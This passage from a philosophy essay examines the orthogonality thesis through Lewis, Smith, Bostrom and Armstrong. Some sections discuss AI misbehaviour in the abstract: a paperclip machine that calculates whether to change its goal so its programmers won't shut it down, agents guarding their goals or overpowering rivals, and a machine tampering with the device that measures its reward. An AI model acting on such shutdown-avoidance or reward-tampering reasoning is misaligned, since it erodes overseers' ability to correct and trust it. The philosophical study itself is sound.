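A rational agent therefore wants things to the extent that they would make G likely. This threatens free pairing more directly than Desire as Belief does. Under Desire as Belief, a rational agent who mistakenly believes that counting sand is good will want to count sand. Under Desire by Necessity, she may still want to count it, but only as a means to G, and her ultimate desire is the same as everyone else's.

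Yet Lewis did not try to refute the view. Campbell reports that he called it a "comparatively simple and unproblematic version" of anti-Humeanism. When Huw Price proposed a variant of Desire as Belief that escapes the proof, Lewis replied that it was really Desire by Necessity, and so "not the right form of anti-Humeanism". Campbell suggests that Lewis was too committed a Humean to think the view had a real chance of being true.

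The equation itself does not restrict an agent's goals. The agent who values only paperclips also satisfies it, if G is the proposition that she gets a paperclip. For her, the value of each act was simply the probability that it would produce a paperclip. The anti-Humean part of Desire by Necessity is the claim that G is the same for everyone. Campbell brings this out by comparing two formulas, where x ranges over rational agents:

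- ∃G∀x∀A: Vₓ(A) = Cₓ(G given A)
- ∀x∃G∀A: Vₓ(A) = Cₓ(G given A)

The first expresses Desire by Necessity, meaning that a single proposition is the measure of value for all rational agents. The second means only that each rational agent has some such measure, which might differ between agents. This is like the difference between specific and generic dependence.

Hume's dictum would seem to rule out the first formula if an agent's rationality were wholly distinct from her desires. But an anti-Humean can reply that wanting the good is part of being rational, just as having Socrates as a member is part of being the set that contains only Socrates. The necessary connection would then hold between things that overlap, which the dictum allows.

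Later work is less favorable to Desire by Necessity. In *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) proves that it can be true together with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. He treats Broome's proposal as the same thesis, so the result is also a problem for Humeans who liked that proposal. Like Lewis's own proof, the result concerns how desires and probabilities fit together, not how good an agent is at planning.

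### Smith's argument from the ideal agent

Smith now thinks that some goals belong to ideal agency. His 1994 account of morality required every possible fully rational agent to converge on the same desires. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) admits that his argument for this convergence failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who study each other's arguments and make their own views as coherent as they can. Shinger ends up with utilitarian desires, and Shcanlon with desires that fit a theory of duties based on what people could agree to. We couldn't say which of them started from bad premises unless we already knew what is worth wanting, which is what Smith was relying on convergence to establish.

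This concession is important because Smith had hoped that knowledge, coherence and good argument would together lead everyone to the same final desires. If they don't, a clever agent could think for as long as it liked and still end up with unusual goals.

His new argument starts from what agents are. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Some kinds of thing come with a standard for ranking their members. A parasite gets its nourishment at the expense of a host, so the best parasites are the ones that do this most successfully.
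2. Agents are a kind of this sort. They form beliefs about means and act on them to satisfy their final desires, and some are better at this than others. Ideal agents are at the top of the ranking, and they do what they have reason to do in any circumstances they might face.
3. We can therefore compare theories about what agents have reason to do. Other things being equal, one theory is better than another if its ideal agents would do what they have reason to do more robustly, meaning that fewer changes in circumstances would stop them.
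4. On a Humean theory, an ideal agent has coherent desires, complete knowledge of means, and self-control. But her success is fragile. Her desires may change, so that she now has reason to frustrate her later self, and other agents may get in her way.
5. Her success would be more robust if all agents wanted everyone to have the abilities they need to satisfy their desires, and wanted not to interfere with one another.
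6. A theory on which agents are open to criticism for lacking these two desires is therefore better than the Humean theory. On that theory, all possible ideal agents want to help and not to interfere.

The last two steps rely heavily on self-control. Suppose that an ideal agent loses her desire not to interfere with others. On Smith's theory, she still has a reason not to interfere, so she can recognise the lapse and use self-control to correct it. On the Humean theory, there may be nothing to correct once the desire has gone. A Humean can stipulate that ideal agents have harmonious desires, but cannot criticise an agent for lacking them.

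The argument assumes, questionably, that what would make an agent's success more secure is part of the standard for being a good agent. A tapeworm would be more secure if no other tapeworm ever competed for its host, but leaving other tapeworms' hosts alone is not part of being a good tapeworm. Smith could reply that agents, unlike tapeworms, can recognise reasons. He says he has shown only that his theory is better than the Humean one, and leaves the argument that it is the best theory for later.

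### Whether the argument excludes skilled agents or ranks them lower

Even if the argument succeeds, it does not rule out a brilliant sand-counter, because an agent without the two desires ranks lower but is still an agent. Smith counts anything as an agent if its behaviour is complex enough to need explaining by desires and beliefs about means. He includes kangaroos, magpies and great white sharks, none of which wants every agent to flourish.

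We can state the point in symbols. Let Ix mean that x is an ideal agent, Sx that x is extremely skilled at prediction and planning, and Hx that x has the two desires to help and not to interfere. The symbol ◇ means "possibly". Smith's conclusion is

□∀x(Ix → Hx),

and this is consistent with

◇∃x(Sx ∧ ¬Hx).

The two would conflict only if extremely skilled agents had to be ideal, that is, if □∀x(Sx → Ix), which Smith does not claim. An agent can fall short of the ideal by having too few skills, knowing too little about means, being instrumentally irrational, or knowing too little about what it has reason to do. The sand-counter could do extremely well in the first three respects, which are roughly what Bostrom means by intelligence, and badly in the last.

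Smith thinks that all reflective agents are subject to moral requirements, whatever they want, but it doesn't follow that they all care about meeting them. He insists that some perverse people do things because of considerations that they know count against doing them. So the sand-counter might know that she has a reason to help others without wanting to help them.

Smith's theory allows an ideal agent to want sand counted for its own sake, as long as she also has suitably strong desires to help and not to interfere. Beyond those two required desires, he thinks that what ideal agents want is up to them, and that they may live in very different ways. His theory excludes only ideal agents who care about nothing but counting sand, or who care about it so much that they neglect everyone else.

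The gap between skill and ideality would remain even if a really skilled agent would see how fragile her success was and acquire the two desires to protect it, because she would be helping others for the sake of the sand. Bostrom similarly argues that an agent has a reason to prevent its final goals from changing, even if it places no value on its future self, because it is more likely to achieve its present goals if it keeps them. The sand-counter could try to secure her own later cooperation in this way, and bargain with other agents or overpower them. Her success might still be more fragile than that of Smith's ideal agents, but an agent can have a goal that is hard to achieve.

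### Bostrom's replies

An opponent who thinks that intelligence would change the sand-counter's goals through her beliefs needs three claims:

- enough intelligence brings certain beliefs about what is good;
- those beliefs bring desires; and
- those desires rule out caring only about sand.

The Humean theory of motivation implies that the second claim is false. Bostrom's other replies do not depend on that theory and address the first and third claims.

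Bostrom answers the first claim by appealing to his narrow definition of intelligence. Even if there are objective moral facts that any fully rational agent would grasp, and nobody could fully grasp them without being motivated by them, an agent might be excellent at instrumental reasoning but lack some other faculty needed for full rationality or for understanding the moral facts.

This reply works only if grasping moral facts takes a separate faculty. Moral rationalists think we can know basic moral facts, if there are any, by reasoning alone, as we know mathematical ones. If they are right, one might expect an agent who can find any proof to discover these moral facts too. Bostrom cannot answer this objection just by refusing to count moral insight as intelligence, because the same ability might produce both the proofs and the insight.

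But the case of Shinger and Shcanlon counts in Bostrom's favour. They follow arguments very well but still disagree because they begin from different moral premises. Mathematical skill would help them see what follows from those premises, but it is not clear that it would help them choose which premises to accept. Skill at prediction doesn't obviously require moral beliefs either. To predict whether Ann will take a bribe, a machine may need to know that *Ann* thinks bribery is wrong, but it need not think so itself.

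Bostrom's suggestion about overriding standing desires is a reply to the third claim. Suppose that believing something to be good always brings a desire of strength 1, while the agent has a desire of strength 10 to count sand. She will count sand whenever the two conflict. So high intelligence can be paired with the final goal of counting sand, which is all that free pairing strictly requires. But she does not care *only* about sand, because she also wants good things for their own sake and will pursue them when that doesn't interfere with counting sand. To get an agent as single-minded as those in Bostrom's examples, we need one of his other replies or the Humean theory.

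### From beliefs and desires to capacities and goals

Even if no belief brings a desire with it, some levels of reasoning capacity might require or exclude certain final goals. Humeans usually argue about one belief and one desire at a time, as Park does with the refrigerator, but independence between such pairs does not guarantee independence between larger combinations. Suppose three coins lie on a table, and the number of heads has to be even. Any two can show heads or tails in any combination, but together they determine the third. Similarly, a desire might be compatible with each of two beliefs but not with both together.

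If Hume's dictum applies to all of an agent's beliefs and desires at once, then no set of beliefs guarantees a desire. But the capacity to reason requires more than beliefs. A student can memorise every theorem in a textbook and still be unable to prove a new one. To reason well, she must also notice which questions are worth asking, compare plans, keep her attention on a problem, and correct her mistakes. Some of these abilities may involve desires.

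While explaining self-control, Smith describes an agent who pinches himself whenever he believes that he has most reason to do one thing but most wants to do another. The pain makes him want to do what he has most reason to do, and he does it. Smith notes that the agent might pinch himself because he wants to be rational for its own sake and believes that pinching himself will help, or the pinch might be a reflex that no desire causes.

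On the first understanding, his ability to act rationally consists partly of a final desire. If every agent above a certain level of reasoning capacity needed such a desire, none of them could care only about sand. The Humean theory of motivation would still be true, as it would be in the case of the imagined agents who must want to survive.

The reflex shows that this kind of self-control does not require a desire to be rational. A sand-counter might also want to be rational only because it helps her count sand, provided she was rational enough to act on *that* desire. But a defender of free pairing would need a similar account of curiosity, attention, persistence and anything else that excellent reasoning requires.

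A defender of the recombination argument does not need to show that beliefs and desires are independent. Suppose that beliefs about goodness always bring matching desires, and that a brilliant agent is certain that counting sand is the only good thing. The agent will then want sand to be counted and nothing else. An opponent would have to show that nobody so brilliant could hold that belief, and the distinction between belief and desire does not help to show this.

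## What kind of possibility recombination establishes

If a defender of the argument from recombination answered these objections and showed that goals and capacities are wholly distinct, she could conclude that some possible world contains a genius who cares only about sand. But Lewis's principle allows any arrangement of duplicates that fits into a spacetime, including arrangements that our laws of nature forbid, so the genius might exist only in worlds with different laws.

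According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis's Metaphysics*, Lewis thinks that a particle's having one fundamental property places no logical or metaphysical constraint on which other fundamental properties it or anything else has. So he should accept that there could be a world containing just two particles with mass, accelerating away from each other. On his view, only the laws of nature rule this out, and other worlds have different laws. Some philosophers might say instead that the nature of mass rules it out.

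A defender of the argument can't close the gap between metaphysical and physical possibility by supposing that our laws hold in every possible world. Everything metaphysically possible would then be physically possible too, but premise (1) would be false. If the laws connect flames with heat in every possible world, no possible world contains a flame without heat. Loewer (1996), in *Humean Supervenience*, notes that Lewis and his critics both assume that the laws are not metaphysically necessary.

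### What Bostrom needs

In his footnote, Bostrom claims only that nearly every pairing is "logically possible". A pairing can meet that standard even if it occurs only in a world with laws unlike ours. *Recombinations, Alien Properties and Laws of Nature* treats it as a conceptual truth that whatever is physically possible is also logically possible, but the converse fails if the laws could have been different.

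Yet Bostrom also uses the thesis to point out dangers in building a superintelligent agent. For that he needs at least physical possibility, because an agent that could exist only under different physical laws would be no danger to us. He also says that it would be easier to create an artificial mind whose only goal is to count sand than one with human-like values. This may be true, but it is a claim about engineering, and it would not follow even if every pairing of goals and cognitive capacities were physically possible.

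According to *Humean Reductionism About Laws of Nature*, a world might count as physically possible if it has the same laws as ours, or if what happens in it merely conforms to our laws. The difference matters because a capacity to reason well is largely a disposition, and Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, holds only that duplicates under the same laws have the same dispositions. If laws are just regularities, a small, uneventful world might conform to all our laws and still have different ones, so a duplicate of a genius in that world might not be a genius. The defender therefore needs more than conformity to our laws.

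### Possible states and possible histories

In *Hume's dictum as a guide to ontology*, Caulton calls a possibility *dynamical* if it obeys a theory's laws of motion. *Kinematical* possibilities include every result of freely varying the things the theory describes, even results its laws forbid. Some of them have the same past but different futures, so they include whole histories as well as momentary states. They are narrower than metaphysical possibilities, which may involve kinds of thing the theory doesn't describe.

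To see the difference, imagine a mind that is either clever or stupid, and that wants either to have sand counted or to be stupid. It changes from one minute to the next according to this law:

| This minute | Next minute |
|---|---|
| Clever, wants sand counted | No change |
| Clever, wants to be stupid | Stupid, wants to be stupid |
| Stupid, wants sand counted | No change |
| Stupid, wants to be stupid | No change |

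If any state could follow any other, there would be 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 histories lasting three minutes. The law allows only four of them, one for each starting state. Every state occurs in at least one lawful history, but the state of being clever and wanting to be stupid occurs only in the first minute. Recombination also allows a history in which the mind stays in that state for all three minutes, because any minute can follow any other.

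Bostrom mentions a similar case, in which an intelligent mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, count this as an exception to the orthogonality thesis. But free pairing requires only that some agent has both the goal and the capacity, however briefly. The pairing could last if the agent could not damage its own mind.

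Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* gives a reason to think that a mind can be intelligent even if it would lose its intelligence as soon as it used it. In Lewis's example, a sorcerer resolves that if anyone strikes a fragile glass, he will instantly cast a spell to stop it from breaking. Lewis says the glass is still fragile until he casts the spell, because it is an exact duplicate of other fragile glasses under the same laws. By the same reasoning, the mind is intelligent until it acts on its desire to be stupid. The comparison isn't perfect, because the sorcerer is outside the glass while the desire is part of the mind. But the mind does use its intelligence at least once if it finds an efficient way to make itself stupid.

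### Goals that mention the agent's own intelligence

Armstrong says that the orthogonality thesis, "taken literally, is false", and goals about one's own intelligence are his main reason. One of his examples is an agent that wants to be much less efficient. Another wants to impress people who want it to be much less efficient. He concedes that an agent might start with such a goal at any level of intelligence. But it would not stay there long, and it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent in the first place. (In the three-minute example, too, no other state leads to being clever and wanting to be stupid.)

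A stranger example involves the Gödel statement for a consistent system of proof, which is a statement the system cannot prove. Armstrong imagines an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement for the more intelligent being it could become, and says this goal is mathematically incompatible with changes in intelligence. Presumably, each time the agent improves, its goal refers to a new statement, the one for a still more intelligent being. But this seems to show at most that the agent will never achieve its goal. Armstrong allows that an agent can have an impossible goal, such as disproving a basic rule of logic, so this is a weak counterexample to free pairing.

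Armstrong defends a narrower thesis than Bostrom's: highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal that is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. The limit on complexity excludes, for example, a goal that would take five planets' worth of material to describe. He leaves out less intelligent agents because, he argues, we can always make an agent stupider. This overlooks that an agent that can no longer tell paperclips from stamps has also lost the goal of getting paperclips. But Bostrom's main idea concerns high intelligence, so the narrower thesis preserves it.

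Goals of this kind are also a problem for the argument from recombination. We can't define the desire to be stupid without mentioning intelligence, so the two are not distinct in the sense of being independently definable, and premise (2) is false of them. Yet a clever mind could have this desire, at least for a moment, so the pairing is possible even though recombination gives us no reason to think so.

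*Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2019) discusses four lines of criticism of Bostrom's theory and related work by Stephen Omohundro, one of which concerns self-referential contradictions. Häggström finds the criticisms "far from conclusive".

### Every environment or only some

The strong and weak orthogonality theses are easier to compare in symbols. Let K(i, g, e) mean that intelligence level i and final goal g are compatible in environment e. If we ignore the exceptions that "more or less" allows for, the two theses are:

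- strong: ∀e ∀i ∀g K(i, g, e)
- weak: ∀i ∀g ∃e K(i, g, e)

The weak thesis allows different pairs to need different environments.

Miller and colleagues' counterexamples to the strong thesis concern agents that have to deal with others. In one, a machine that cares only about paperclips learns that its programmers may turn it off. It can't reassure them with a promise, because they know it would break the promise once it was safe. So it actually changes its goal, giving equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want.

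An agent can serve a goal by giving it up. Suppose the machine will make a million paperclips if it keeps its goal and the programmers leave it running, but there is only a 10 per cent chance that they will. If it changes its goal in a way they can check, the chance rises to 90 per cent, but it will make only half as many paperclips if left running. The expected number of paperclips is 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000 if it keeps its goal and 0.9 × 500,000 = 450,000 if it changes it, so by the standard of its original goal, it should change.

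Miller and colleagues think that an agent far more powerful than all others would have no such reason to change. At the other extreme, many equally matched agents might compete so fiercely that any slight disadvantage was fatal. Agents that kept much of their original goals could then lose to those that cared only about what helped them survive, and the survivors might all end up with almost the same goal.

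These examples count against the strong thesis only if "compatible" means that the pairing can last. Even in the most competitive environment, an agent could have its original goal for a moment before changing it or dying. If a moment is enough, recombination supports the step from the weak thesis to the strong one quite well. An agent and its rivals are separate bodies, like a dragon and a unicorn. So if a sand-loving genius could exist alone, a duplicate of her could exist among a thousand rivals, and given suitable laws she would have the same goal and the same capacity. But recombination doesn't establish whether she would keep her goal there, and it is harder to show that she could exist at all.

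### Armstrong's constructive argument

Armstrong takes on that task without citing Lewis. He assumes that artificial minds with human-level intelligence are possible, and tries to show how agents with almost any goal could exist.

1. We can pair any measurable goal with a signal that rewards an agent for achieving it. AIXI, the theoretical reasoner, is the best possible seeker of reward, whatever signal we plug in.
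2. A super-agent like AIXI with goal G could design an efficient agent with the same goal that could exist in our world. So that agent is physically possible, even if its designer is not.
3. If people can build human-level artificial minds at all, they can give them an extremely wide range of goals. They could copy the goals of any human being who has ever lived, push those goals to extremes, or combine several agents in one machine.
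4. Suppose that people can also build an "Oracle", a superintelligent machine that accurately answers their questions. They could connect it to a human-level machine with goal G, which would ask about the results of its options and choose the best one. The whole system would be superintelligent and have goal G.

Armstrong claims only to have made the thesis more likely for agents that people could build, not to have proved it. He also tries to shift the burden of proof. He argues that anyone who denies that an efficient agent with goal G could exist in our world must say that a highly motivated society would fail to design one, even with a million years and huge resources.

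This argument has a clear advantage over the one from recombination, because from the second step on it is about agents that could exist under our laws of nature. But it still relies on intelligence being independent of goals, and we should check where.

At step 1, the reward signal can vary while AIXI's intelligence stays the same. A commenter on Armstrong's earlier draft objected that AIXI can maximise only its reward, not something in the world such as the amount of sand counted. If it could get the reward without counting any sand, it would. The published version replaces the draft's utility functions, which measure how much an agent wants each outcome, with reward signals, but this doesn't remove the difficulty. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* discusses a machine that tampers with the device that measures its success, and concludes that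 we were mistaken about the machine's final goal, which was to get a high reading all along. So AIXI shows that great intelligence can *serve* almost any goal, which few people doubt, but not that a great intelligence could have almost any *final* goal.

Step 2 assumes that the designer would succeed. No designer, however intelligent, could arrange four black or white tiles in a symmetrical row with an odd number of black ones. If efficiency and a love of sand excluded each other in our world, the super-agent would fail in the same way. It might also decide that the best sand-counting machine was one that wanted something else and counted sand as a means. Armstrong would probably say that this machine still had the goal of counting sand, since he counts an agent as having a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. But by that test, someone who fills in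 forms wherever she works, only to pay her rent, might count as wanting to fill in forms for its own sake.

At step 3, copying human goals gives only pairings that already exist, and going beyond them again raises the question of whether goals and cognitive capacities are independent. Armstrong suggests introducing random changes into a mind to give it new goals, but he admits this would probably make it less intelligent. He thinks evolution or other improvements could then raise its intelligence without undoing all the change in its goals.

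The Oracle in step 4 is the most persuasive part of the argument. It resembles the earlier proposal to connect the sand-counter's goal store to the theorem-prover's planner, except that the two parts exchange questions and answers, so they don't need to share an internal code. But the human-level machine couldn't feasibly ask about every possible plan. With twenty steps and ten options at each step, there are 10²⁰ plans, and asking about them all at a thousand questions a second would take about three billion years. The machine would do better to ask which plan would get the most sand counted. An Oracle that could answer this for any goal would already be able to plan for any goal, so the argument rests on the assumption that this ability doesn't depend on the Oracle's own goals, if it has any.

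Another commenter on the draft suggested that this assumption might be false because an agent may need philosophical ability to improve itself beyond a certain level, and the same ability may reliably lead it to adopt one particular goal. Armstrong replied that he was trying to show that this was very unlikely, not impossible. That is reasonable for his purposes, but it means his argument does not establish free pairing for every level of intelligence.

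*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* objects on physical grounds that an intelligence separated from values would face too many possibilities for any physical computer to work out a realistic utility function. Even if this is right, the pairing might still be metaphysically possible. The objection is strong against an agent that tries to evaluate every possibility, but a sand-counter could ignore most possibilities that have no bearing on sand. The paper also says that large language models, which answer questions on almost any topic, take their goals from users' requests. If so, they are some evidence that one set of abilities can serve many different goals, though the paper adds that these models absorb human values from their training text.

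So Armstrong still needs a premise about independence, but a more modest one than premise (2). The premise is that skill at finding means to a goal does not depend on having some other final goal. This could be true even if goals and capacities overlapped, and we can test it by examining particular designs.

### Likelihood and the way minds come about

Even if every pairing of goals and cognitive capacities were physically possible, we would not know how common any of them was. Suppose two workshops each produce a hundred geniuses. In one workshop, 99 want to survive and one wants sand counted, and in the other the numbers are reversed. Both pairings are possible in both workshops, but someone who met a genius would need to know which workshop the genius came from to make a good guess about what she wanted.

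*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* adds a probability distribution over an agent's possible goals to make claims about what the agent is likely to do. The distribution represents ignorance about what the agent wants. This is sensible when we know nothing else, but the probabilities are a further assumption and do not follow from the goals being possible. They also do not measure how often a workshop produces each goal.

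To find that out, we have to look at how minds come about. Evolution, for example, may have linked intelligence to social motives in many species. Bostrom suggests that an artificial mind copied in detail from a person's brain might inherit that person's motives and keep some of them even after becoming superintelligent. But he warns that the copying could easily corrupt them. He also says that if designers are good enough at giving a machine the goal they choose, we can predict its goal from theirs.

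Armstrong likewise expects any particular team to use specific methods, probably aimed at a narrow range of goals. He thinks that for designers the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. In his draft he went further and predicted that people about to create the first artificial minds would know enough to expect particular goals, either the ones the designers wanted or specific errors. Even then, people might in theory be able to build a mind with any goal.
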